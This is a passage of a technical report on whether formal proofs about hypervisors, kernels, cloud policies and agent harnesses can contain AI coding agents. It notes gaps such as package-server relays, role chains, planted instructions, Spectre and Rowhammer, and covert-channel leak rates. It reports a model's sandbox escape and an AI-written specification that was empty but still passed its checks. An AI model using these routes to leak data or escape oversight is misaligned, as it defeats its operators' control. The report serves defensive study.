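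*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists an independent review under validation, but NCC Group, a security consultancy, carried it out in 2023, before AWS had announced the engine. The review examined claims about AWS's own staff, such as the claim that they cannot put their own code on the servers. The people behind the Nitro proofs are highly qualified and include Paulson, who created Isabelle. For now, though, customers have to take AWS's word that the theorems match its summaries of them.

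### Guarding a guest against its host

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents a security module, written in Rust and verified with Verus, for confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The processor encrypts the memory of these machines so that even the hypervisor can't read it. Because the hypervisor is untrusted, a confidential virtual machine can't rely on it for security services and needs a small trusted module inside it to provide them.

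The proof was hard because a hostile hypervisor can interrupt the module and change the state of the hardware at any moment. The team proved one set of results about an abstract machine that includes the hypervisor's interference, and another about the module's own code. Checking the proofs takes about six minutes on a 32-core computer. While working on the proof, the team found a subtle requirement for confidentiality that AMD had overlooked in its own module.

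| System | Properties proved | Code covered | Main assumptions | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity of guests | Core hypercalls, power management, utility calls, some abort handling | Rust compiler and hardware are correct | All AWS Graviton5 machines since June 2026 |
| SeKVM | The same | Core of 3,800 lines | Compiler, machine model and Coq are correct; system starts clean; guests don't reveal their own data; no side channels | Research system for Arm |
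| VeriSMo | Functional correctness, secure information flow, confidentiality and integrity of guests | The module, except a cryptographic library verified elsewhere | Processor is correct; no physical attacks | Research system, run on Microsoft's Hyper-V with a modified Linux guest |

### Protecting the outside from the guest

All three systems protect a guest. Wilson lists insiders, cloud operators, other customers and even the customer's own administrators as people a cloud customer may want protection from. Containment requires protecting all of these people from the guest. The two aims overlap because protecting every guest from other guests also limits what each guest can do to the others.

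Suppose the company rents two Graviton5 machines and runs the coding agent in one and the package server in the other. The integrity theorem applies directly, so nothing the agent does through the covered operations can change the package server's memory or registers, however hostile or clever the agent is. Half of the confidentiality result also applies, in that the agent cannot read the package server's private data. SeKVM would give the company the same protection, and its threat model explicitly allows the attacker to control the neighbouring virtual machines.

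The other half of the confidentiality result prevents outsiders from taking the project's source code out of the agent's own machine, but it doesn't prevent the agent from sending the code out. Li and colleagues assume that a protected guest does not reveal its own data, "whether on purpose or by accident", but a hostile agent would reveal it on purpose. The AWS theorem likewise makes an exception for information that a guest may release. So the two proofs give almost no support to the half of the company's claim that rules out passing code, data or passwords to anyone outside.

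A less obvious gap lies in the untrusted part of each hypervisor. If an agent breaks out of a virtual machine on SeKVM and takes over KServ, other customers' data stays safe, as the design intends. But containment has failed, because KServ includes the host's Linux kernel, which the agent now controls. The agent could change the host's files and settings and use its network connection, and the theorem would still be true.

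The same worry applies to the Nitro Hypervisor, but less strongly. AWS has stripped it down and removed any means of logging in to it, so an attacker has much less to exploit. But the published integrity result covers other virtual machines, not the hypervisor that creates and schedules them.

On AWS's servers, networking and storage run on separate hardware called Nitro Cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one controller as the only gateway between the server and the systems that manage AWS's computing, storage and networks. AWS has applied formal methods to the code that starts this controller. The isolation theorems don't cover the cards or the network rules the company sets, and where the agent can send messages depends on both.

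VeriSMo helps even less, because it assumes the hypervisor is hostile and protects the agent's machine from it. Encrypted memory might make it harder for the company to see what a misbehaving agent is doing. The module could still be useful because it can produce a signed report of the software a guest started with, which would help the company show that a task began in the claimed configuration.

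### Whether agents run on verified hypervisors

AWS also sells sandboxes meant for agents, which add a layer that a buyer could easily confuse with the verified one. In June 2026 AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or by AI. In November it launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give each workload its own microVM, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). Both use AWS's Firecracker software, which is separate from the Isolation Engine. Wilson credits Firecracker with the "same security-first approach", which is a much weaker claim than a theorem. If a company puts ten agents in ten microVMs on one rented Graviton5 machine, the Isolation Engine separates that machine from its neighbours but does not separate the agents from each other.

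Neither Saidi nor Amazon Science names an AI laboratory that uses the engine to contain agents, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has publicly said that it runs agents on a verified hypervisor. A laboratory that rents a Graviton5 machine gets the engine automatically, so some may be using it without saying so. To rely on the proofs in a containment claim, a laboratory would have to name the type of machine and say whether each agent has its own.

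## What can be proved about configuration and network rules

A verified kernel or hypervisor enforces whatever access rights someone gives it. Suppose a company runs its coding agent on seL4, and during setup an engineer accidentally gives the agent's partition the capability for the network card. The agent can then send the code it is working on to anyone. The kernel still meets its specification and the integrity theorem still holds, because the agent has the authority to use the card. The seL4 project promises strong security only "when used correctly", so the company needs separate evidence that the rights match what it intended.

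### Writing down and installing the rights

On seL4, engineers can write the intended rights in a language called capDL. A capDL file describes a snapshot of who holds which capabilities, as seL4's *capDL Language Specification* explains. For the running example, leaving out each partition's own memory, the important lines would amount to this:

The agent may write to the request buffer and read from the reply buffer. The gateway may read from the request buffer, write to the reply buffer, and control the network card.

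Real descriptions are much longer. *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (Boyton, Andronick and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with 3,500 objects and 3,600 capabilities that took 2,500 lines of hand-written code to set up. A mistake in any of those lines could give a program a right it shouldn't have.

The team's alternative was a general start-up program that reads a capDL file and carries it out. When seL4 starts, this program holds the capabilities to all the free memory. It creates the objects, sets up each program's memory and threads, hands out the capabilities and finally starts the threads. The team used Isabelle/HOL to prove a theorem about it, which in simplified form is:

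> If the capDL file is well formed and the program starts with valid information about the machine, every object in the file has its own counterpart in the system once the program finishes, set up as the file describes.

According to seL4's *capDL Loader*, the finished system contains only what the file lists, apart from some capabilities that the start-up program keeps but cannot use after it ends. The proof is 8,100 lines long and relies on another 10,500 lines of proofs about the kernel's interface. Boyton's *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel* connects it to the proof that the kernel itself is correct.

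The proof covers the program's algorithm but not the C code that implements it, and the C code accepts some features that the proof leaves out. Boyton and colleagues also list scheduling as a limitation. The confidentiality theorem applies only between partitions that the scheduler keeps apart, so the company would have to show separately that it had set up the schedule correctly. seL4's list of verified configurations includes the set-up proof for only one build, on a 32-bit Arm board without the hypervisor mode that the agent's virtual machine needs.

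Even a perfect start-up program would install the engineer's mistake, because the capDL file would contain it. But the mistake would now be one line in a file, which a person or a program could check before the server starts. That check has to cover more than the rights each program starts with, because programs can pass capabilities on. Boyton analyses this with a "take-grant" model, in which a program with a take right over another can copy that program's capabilities. If the agent had a take right over the gateway, it could get control of the network card even though the file never listed the card under the agent.

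In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024) present a framework that saves engineers from writing thousands of capabilities by hand. Engineers describe only the programs, the memory they share and the channels between them. The team used automatic solvers to verify the translation from this description to capDL, and can rerun them after a change without rewriting a proof. Some gaps prevent an end-to-end proof. The framework also requires engineers to know every program and every possible interaction when they build the system. A server with one fixed place for an agent could meet that requirement, but Weibel and colleagues consider the requirement incompatible with cloud hosting.

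### Access policies as formulas

If the company rents its machines from AWS instead, its access policies and network rules do the job of the capDL file. An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each statement names a principal (the user or program making the request), an action and a resource. AWS's tool Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain, a request succeeds if it matches at least one allow statement, A, and no deny statement, D:

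> (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

To check a policy, someone writes a second policy that allows only what is acceptable. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a formula true, then looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second doesn't. If no such request exists, the solver proves that every possible request allowed by the first policy is also allowed by the second. If one does exist, the solver produces it as a counterexample.

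The paper's example is a university course. The intended policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another policy lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Someone worried about students cheating might miss that this policy lets anyone who isn't a student read the answers, along with files such as the class roster. Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check a policy every time somebody edits it.

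The company still has to choose the right property to check. One of Zelkova's standard checks is whether a policy allows public access. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) explains that a policy can count as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. This is a reasonable way to catch accidental exposure, but an agent trying to leak source code needs only one address.

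Checking one policy at a time can also give the wrong answer. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a role called Ace (a role is an identity with its own permissions) that asks to read a storage bucket belonging to a different AWS account. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole, and a policy within that account lets Ace read the bucket. AWS allows the request. But a tool that looked for Ace in the bucket's policy would find nothing and conclude that Ace had no access. The newer model therefore evaluates the bucket's policy for both Ace and the account. It allows the request if no policy explicitly denies it and:

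> Ace's own policy allows it, and the bucket's policy allows it for Ace or for Ace's account.

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with AWS's real authorisation software on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's documentation did not fully describe. On a random million requests, the median answer took 182 milliseconds. The solver's answers are proofs about the model, but the evidence that the model matches AWS comes from tests. Those tests are good, since they try every combination of policy types and outcomes, but they assume that Zelkova handles individual policies correctly.

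### The path through the package server

An agent with no permission to use any AWS resource might still have a network connection to the outside world. AWS built Tiros to look for such connections. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Tiros combines general rules about how AWS networks behave, a snapshot of one customer's machines and settings, and a query, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in to any of the machines. It answers the query without sending any packets. Even the simplified packet header in the model has 104 bits of addresses, ports and protocol, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. That is too many to test one by one, but a solver can treat the bits as unknowns and cover every case at once.

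On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. It could also usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 machines. However, it took almost an hour on an artificial network that had only 10,000 machines but a vast number of separate paths, while the other solver took 81 seconds.

In the running example, the virtual machine may connect to the package server. Suppose the package server may also connect to the internet, so that it can fetch new packages. Write D(x, y) if the network rules let x connect directly to y. The snapshot then contains:

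> D(machine, server)
> D(server, internet)

The company asks whether D(machine, internet) holds. It doesn't, because the rules block every packet from the virtual machine to the internet, so the check correctly passes. But the company wanted to know whether the agent could get information out, and it asked only about direct connections.

To find indirect paths, the model needs a rule about chains. Tiros has one for SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer, which covers an attacker who logs in to one machine and from there to the next. For the package server, a similar rule could define R(x, y), meaning that x can reach y either directly or through other machines:

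> R(x, y) if D(x, y).
> R(x, z) if R(x, y), y relays requests, and D(y, z).

If the company adds the fact that the package server relays requests, the solver derives R(machine, internet) and the check fails. Without that fact, the check passes on the same rules and snapshot. The company can't tell from the snapshot whether the server relays requests, because that depends on the server's software and not on the network settings.

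The company's containment claim assumes that the package server forwards nothing on the agent's behalf. A formal model that leaves out forwarding makes the same assumption. A server that fetches missing packages when a client asks for them relays at least the package's name. A server that hands out stored copies isn't supposed to relay anything, but a flaw in its software could let the agent use it as a relay. In July 2026, OpenAI's package server failed to keep agents off the internet.

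The safer assumption is that every machine relays everything until somebody shows otherwise. This will raise false alarms, but the company can respond to each one by removing a connection or finding evidence about a service. Here the company could cut the package server off from the internet and have staff load approved packages onto it, which would remove the path through that server even under this pessimistic assumption. The relay to the AI model would still raise an alarm if the model's server could reach the internet, and the company can't remove that relay without disabling the agent.

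Backes and colleagues report that Bridgewater, a hedge fund, uses Tiros to prove properties of new network designs, and they write that this assures there are no paths for stealing data. That claim is too strong unless the model includes every service that might pass data along. The proofs still rule out a large class of configuration mistakes, which is valuable in a network too complicated to check by eye.

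### What else the model can miss

Solvers reason about a description of the cloud, and the description may be wrong. Backes and colleagues report Tiros's speed and scale but no comparison with traffic on real networks. A second, separately written model would help, because the same mistake is less likely to appear in both. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how Batfish can check network paths in AWS. But Batfish also works from settings that AWS supplies, so it would not reveal a case where AWS's network failed to follow them.

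Permissions can form chains just as connections can. Xu, Guo and colleagues give an example with three roles in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*. A program using role R1 can take on role R2, and from there role R3, which has the right to change R1's permissions. The program can therefore make itself an administrator, although each role might look harmless alone. Network analysis would not find this path, because it involves no forbidden connection.

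If the agent finds another role's password in the project's files, it can make requests as that role. An access analysis would correctly show that the role may make those requests, but it cannot represent the fact that the agent now holds the password. A rule that approves a website by name has a similar weakness, because the website's owner can change which computer the name points to. Even a fixed address may serve many customers, as in the Cowork leak, where a proof that the agent could reach only approved addresses would have been true but would not have prevented the leak.

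### Changes after the check

All these analyses apply to the configuration at one moment, but a running system's settings can gradually move away from what was intended (configuration drift). Many companies write their cloud settings as code and check the code before using it, but Xu and colleagues point out that people later change settings by hand, and that some properties appear only once the system is deployed. An administrator can usually open a new connection in a cloud account within minutes. Drift is much less of a problem in a fixed seL4 system, because after the start-up program ends, programs can gain new rights only through existing capabilities.

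The usual answer is to repeat the checks, and Xu and colleagues built a tool that does this. It reads the settings of deployed resources and tests them against security rules at regular intervals. AWS also uses it to review services before launch. The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours, and developers marked fewer than 7% of its findings as not useful. A single large review can still be slow. One that covered 457,370 resources took over 12 hours.

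Repeated checks limit how long a bad setting can go unnoticed, but they don't prove the settings were good between checks. Suppose the company scans its network every hour. An engineer could open a connection just after one scan and close it just before the next, and neither scan would show it. The company's containment claim covers a single task, and a short task could start and finish while the connection was open.

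Checking each change before it takes effect is therefore better, with regular scans to catch changes that bypass the check. Barnett and colleagues describe a tool at Amazon that does this for policies covering a whole organisation. The company running the agent could also forbid changes to the agent's network during a task.

To decide which settings to protect most carefully, the company could use AWS's VPC Reachability Analyzer, which looks for network paths between two points. When the rules block a path, the analysis in *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths* identifies every setting that a customer would have to change to open it. AWS built this to help customers fix broken connections, but it works equally well for finding the settings that keep an agent contained. If only one rule separates the agent from the internet, the containment claim depends on everyone who can edit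 that rule, and the company should make sure that the agent's own role cannot.

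## Proofs written for AI agents, and the dispute over provable containment

Network rules limit where an agent's messages can go, but an agent also acts through tools, some of which run outside its sandbox with their own permissions. A tool that issues refunds or sends email can do damage without making a forbidden connection. The harness that makes these tool calls is ordinary software, and in 2026 several groups began proving properties of such programs.

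### A verified layer between the model and its tools

Moon and Varshney call this program the containment layer. The AI model sends it typed actions, which are requests that must take one of a few fixed forms, such as "read this file". The layer carries out or refuses each action. Anything the layer does to the outside world is a boundary event, and a policy lists the acceptable events. The proof represents the AI model as an empty procedure that may return any action at any time, so the proof does not depend on the model's training, honesty or intelligence.

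The rest of the method is refinement, as in the seL4 proof. It relates an abstract description of a safe layer to a detailed description of the real one. Here the two layers must also start in matching states, and matching steps must respond to the same action with matching events. If the abstract layer's step obeys the policy, the detailed layer's step must obey it too.

The theorem is then:

If the abstract layer obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the detailed layer refines the abstract layer, then every event the detailed layer emits obeys the policy.

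The proof uses refinement to match any run of the detailed layer, step by step, with a run of the abstract layer that has the same actions. The abstract run obeys the policy by assumption, so the detailed run does too. A refused action counts as an event with no effect, so the theorem limits what the layer does as well as what it writes in its log.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines, with four kinds of action. Under their policy, the agent may read only files in its workspace folder, may call only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. They proved the theorem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and used it to translate the verified code into Python. When they gave the Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

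The theorem covers the detailed description of the layer, not the running Python. It leaves out the operating system, sandbox, hardware, language runtime, timing and side channels. Users also have to trust the translation into Python and the code that reads the model's raw output. Above all, the agent must have no way to affect the outside world except through the layer. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity" and recommend putting a sandbox underneath to help enforce it.

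This method suits a coding agent poorly because the agent needs to run commands. Moon and Varshney write that a generic shell action, which runs any command, "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The theorem would prove only that the layer passes commands to the shell, and the shell can do whatever the virtual machine allows. In the running example, the harness also runs in the same virtual machine as those commands, so an agent that took over the machine could bypass the layer. The company would gain more by putting a verified layer outside the machine, in front of the package server, whose only action is to fetch a named package from an approved list.

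Agents with narrower jobs are much better candidates for formal verification. *LEANGUARD* (2026) puts a checker between small AI models and their tools, and the checker applies policies written in the proof language Lean. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none and their success at the tasks did not change significantly. When the checker blocks a call, it can search for a similar one that the policy allows and return it with a proof.

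### Permitted actions that do harm

A policy limits the form of an action, but the action's effects depend on the world outside. For example, the file rule in PocketFlow's published theorem is that a file's path must begin with the name of the workspace folder. This rule concerns only the text of the path. Which file the operating system then opens depends on the file system, and the proof doesn't cover that. Similarly, a request to install an approved package looks the same whether or not somebody has tampered with the package.

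Harm can also come from a combination of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that instructions planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful series of tool calls, each ordinary on its own. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but it shouldn't email a customer's record to a stranger.

A policy that keeps track of earlier actions can catch some of these cases. *Tether* (2026) describes a system in which users write such a policy and name a bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent. The system then looks for either a proof that no sequence of actions, however long, leads to that state, or a sequence that does. But the policy can use only the facts it has, so if nothing records which addresses belong to customers, no rule can tell a customer from a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification*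 found that the value of this kind of monitoring depends as much on what the action log records as on what the policy language can express.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a policy can "leave safety gaps despite being enforced correctly". To address this, it requires a proof for each tool call, covering every outcome that the tool's formal description allows. This is stricter, but someone still has to describe the tool correctly.

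### Arithmetic flaws in sandbox code

Moon and Varshney's layer depends on the sandbox underneath, and few sandboxes have proofs. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, proposes a check that takes much less work than a proof. Blain's company makes a tool that searches C and C++ code for a few kinds of flaw, mainly arithmetic ones, and uses a solver to determine whether each suspicious calculation can go wrong.

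Suppose a program reserves memory for n items of 16 bytes each and stores the total as a 32-bit number. If the total reaches 2³², the stored number wraps round to something small, and the program reserves too little memory. The solver can prove that this never happens if n is at most 2²⁸ − 1, because:

> 16 × (2²⁸ − 1) = 2³² − 16

This proof holds for every permitted n, but it covers only one multiplication. It doesn't show that the program enforces the limit on n, or that anything else in the program is right. A sandbox could pass Blain's check and still give the agent a password, because the check doesn't cover logic errors that involve no arithmetic. A proof of functional correctness, like the seL4 team's, would rule out those errors too.

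The paper's title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that escaped a sandbox during a test in April 2026. Blain didn't have that sandbox's code and instead examined other software, including two NASA flight systems and a cryptographic library. The library's developers merged a fix. Blain argues that the tool would have found the flaw behind the escape if it was one of the arithmetic kinds the tool covers, but Anthropic has not said what the flaw was. The paper is therefore decent evidence that solvers find real bugs in widely used code, but very weak evidence about the escape.

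### Provable safety and its critics

Some researchers want to use proofs for far more than securing a sandbox. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more capable than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove something false. They want hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a checkable proof that it meets a specification. They would also require a proof of safety before a physical device, such as a DNA synthesiser or a drone, could operate. The properties they hope to prove include "never escapes".

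*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more careful version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain, if feasible.

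In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects that this only replaces one problem with another, because someone must then show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks far too large to verify, and says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body.

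Nora Ammann replies to both in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. To screen a virus, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that such cautious models are feasible and still informative "risible". In biology the critics seem to have the better case, since Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

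Most of these objections don't apply to a narrow claim about isolation. A kernel proof covers every request that any program could make, so nobody has to verify the neural network. It also needs no theory of viruses or human psychology, because the forbidden effects are changes to memory and files, and messages to the wrong place. Cautious models are also easy to find, since the seL4 theorems are still informative if we assume that the agent may request anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system.

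The gap between software and physical reality matters for isolation. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's essay, writes that proofs about software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels, but that proofs covering physical attacks require models of the device. An agent that can run any code on a real processor may not be limited to the designed channels. An agent that cannot change a network rule may still be able to persuade an engineer to change it, and a proof about the kernel does not rule this out. Somebody also has to confirm that the server is actually running the verified software.

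Ammann presents the programme as a way to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful answers from it, and one of the proposals applies directly to covert channels. If the AI must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is, it can only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. This works for a question with a single right answer, but a coding agent can fix most bugs in many ways, and its choice among them could carry a hidden message. Here Ammann suggests capping the information in the choice, which is similar to Lampson's idea of limiting the rate of a leak.

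### Whether containment is uncomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that provable containment is impossible in principle. Its proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T halts on I.

Now suppose that a procedure called Harm could decide whether any given program will harm people. Build a program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so:

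> Harm answers "yes" exactly when T stops on input I.

The procedure Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Under this definition, a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy must therefore let every harmless action through, which isolation doesn't require. A network filter that allows only traffic to the package server and the relay will block many harmless messages, and it never has to predict what any message would do.

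*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor of this kind judges tool calls. The monitor holds a state s, which records the facts relevant to the policy. When the agent requests call t, the monitor works out the next state, Δ(s, t), before anything happens:

> Allow t only if the policy permits the state Δ(s, t).

If the policy forbids the state that a call would produce, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old state. It checks one step at a time, without having to determine what the agent will eventually do.

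The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes a related point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers can design particular programs to be verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this and answer that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way. CSER disagrees, but the disagreement hardly matters for isolation, because the program to verify is the kernel or the filter, which people can keep simple however arbitrary the agent is.

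The impossibility proof relies on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that running T does no harm by itself because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in their proof, is isolated from the external world. They also accept that people could completely isolate a superintelligence, but object that they would then lose its benefits.

The theorem does apply when somebody wants to use what the agent produces. It rules out a checker that accepts every harmless program the agent writes and rejects every harmful one. The company can still have a checker that rejects every harmful program if it is willing to reject some harmless ones too. Its containment claim avoids the problem by excluding what happens when someone later runs the agent's code, so the company needs other evidence before running that code.

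### What cheaper proofs change

A more practical objection used to be that formal verification takes too much work, but AI is quickly weakening that objection. Tegmark and Omohundro split the work of producing proof-carrying code into four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they called the last two the really hard ones. Ammann reports that the best score on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for automated provers, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. Those figures are already old, and Claude's 2026 proofs about a Lean checker and open-source libraries show how much further the tools have come.

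AI also did most of the work on PocketFlow. Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which two Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Dafny checked each path through the agent's program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. They made only four runs, on two small agents, so it is unclear how much more time and computation a large framework would need. Still, proofs that need little of either would help a great deal with updates, since a company could prove its software again after every change instead of relying on an old proof.

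The same experiment shows how an easily obtained proof can be worthless. One of the agents read documents from an approved list. The template for specifications had a field for tool calls but none for documents. In one version of the pipeline, the AI could see the agent's code while writing the specification, and it left the tool-call field empty. Dafny then proved that every tool call in the field was approved, which was true because there were none. That property did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

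Moon and Varshney built three checks to catch bad specifications. The specification had to be well formed, a version with the substance of the proof removed had to fail, and a version with a planted mistake had to fail. The empty property passed all three. In another version of the pipeline, the AI could not see the code and used the tool-call field to stand for documents, which produced a real restriction. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each property concerns something that can happen.

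Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of writing specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Ammann suggests using AI to search a specification for surprising consequences. Both ideas are sensible, but neither settles whether the assumptions hold in a particular building, on a particular server. An AI system might soon prove that the software on the company's package server forwards only package names to the internet, but somebody would still have to decide whether the names themselves are an acceptable leak.

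## What hardware experiments and bug hunts find outside the proofs

Even if somebody proved that the package server forwards only package names, a program might still learn something by measuring how long the server takes to answer each request. The proofs about kernels, hypervisors and agent software all describe a simplified computer. Experiments on real hardware, and searches for bugs in programs that already have proofs, show how much the simplification leaves out.

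### Why timing escapes a proof

seL4's confidentiality theorem compares what a partition can see in two possible runs of the system, but it counts only the contents of memory, registers and other storage. The model has no clock and no cache, so it can't represent two runs in which the partition gets the same answer at different speeds.

Suppose the agent reads the value 7 from its own memory. If the value is in the cache, this might take 5 nanoseconds. If another program has since filled the cache with its own data, the processor has to go to main memory, which might take 100. The theorem compares only the values, but a program with a clock can compare the times too:

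> In the model: 7 and 7
> On a real processor: (7, 5 nanoseconds) and (7, 100 nanoseconds)

The agent has learned that the other program was using that part of the cache, even though the theorem is still true of the model. Any shared resource that affects speed can leak information in this way, including the circuits that predict a program's next step and those that control access to memory. seL4 acknowledges that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

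The agent could receive or send information through such a leak. If it times the gateway to work out the package server's password, it is receiving through a side channel, because the gateway reveals the password by accident. It is sending through a covert channel if it varies its own use of the machine so that an accomplice in a neighbouring virtual machine can reconstruct the project's code.

The difference matters because one common defence works only against side channels. In constant-time programming, engineers write a program so that its running time doesn't depend on its secrets. This is difficult even when nobody is trying to leak them. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) warns that compilers can turn constant-time code into code whose path depends on a secret. The technique is useless against a covert channel, because the sender decides what code to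 run.

### Flaws in processors, memory and graphics chips

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the abandoned work remain in the cache. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack that exploit this, Meltdown and Spectre. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. Spectre causes wrong predictions while a victim program runs, and the traces they leave reveal the program's data.

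*Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports that Spectre-type attacks can defeat the isolation between containers and between virtual machines. They can also defeat enclaves, which are protected areas that even the operating system should not be able to read. Defence against these attacks was still an open problem on Intel's and AMD's commercial enclave platforms, and both companies left it to programmers.

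These attacks break the assumption that the hardware model includes every channel that can carry information. Meltdown also breaks the more basic assumption that the processor stops programs from reading the kernel's memory.

According to Drean and colleagues, some of the most powerful Spectre attacks need only a little memory shared between the attacker and the victim. In the seL4 design for the running example, the agent and the gateway share the two buffers that carry package requests and replies. The theorem would still imply that the agent cannot read the gateway's password, but a vulnerable processor might leak it anyway.

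In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another such flaw, VMScape. On many AMD processors and some older Intel ones, it let a virtual machine read the memory of the host program that emulates its hardware. The proofs about SeKVM, the verified version of Linux's hypervisor, would not have ruled out this attack, because they exclude side channels and treat that host program as untrusted.

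Memory errors are worse for a proof than timing leaks. The models behind the kernel and hypervisor proofs assume something like this:

> If nothing writes to address a, the value at a stays the same.

Rowhammer, which researchers first described in 2014, breaks the assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts, because intensive use of some memory cells can change the values in neighbouring ones. All of seL4's theorems depend on this assumption, including integrity and functional correctness, whereas timing leaks threaten only confidentiality. If a changed value were in a page table or in the kernel's record of capabilities, the agent could gain access that nobody had given it.

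Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation for AI models, have their own memory. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto produced Rowhammer errors in the memory of an Nvidia GPU and used them to cut the accuracy of AI models from about 80% to under 1%. A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory directly, and seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. A coding agent's sandbox usually doesn't need a GPU, so the company can avoid this problem by not providing one. The server that runs the model does need GPUs, so a claim about that second boundary has to account for them.

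TEE.fail, published in October 2025, describes a physical attack that used cheap equipment to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems for confidential virtual machines, the encrypted kind that VeriSMo protects. VeriSMo's proofs assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, and seL4's assume that nobody has tampered with it. An agent can't physically handle the hardware, so it is unlikely to escape this way. But the stolen keys included ones that processors use to sign reports of what software they are running, so someone with physical access to the hardware could forge evidence that an agent started in the claimed configuration.

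### How much a slow leak matters

The speed of a channel can decide whether a containment claim survives it. Take a channel that carries 10 bits a second. A 256-bit key, the usual length for strong encryption, gets out in:

> 256 ÷ 10 = 25.6 seconds

A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it through this channel at 10 bits per second would take 8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 25,000 years. The agent therefore can't copy the weights out this way for all practical purposes, but it can leak a password within half a minute.

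Drean and colleagues cite real rates from 15 bits an hour for NetSpectre, an attack across a network, to over a megabyte a second for channels through a cache that several processor cores share. The table applies these rates, and the example's 10 bits a second, to three things an agent might want to send.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 10 megabytes of source code | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
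| 15 bits an hour | 17 hours | 600 years | 61 million years |
| 10 bits a second | 26 seconds | 3 months | 25,000 years |
| 1 megabyte a second | 32 microseconds | 10 seconds | 12 days |

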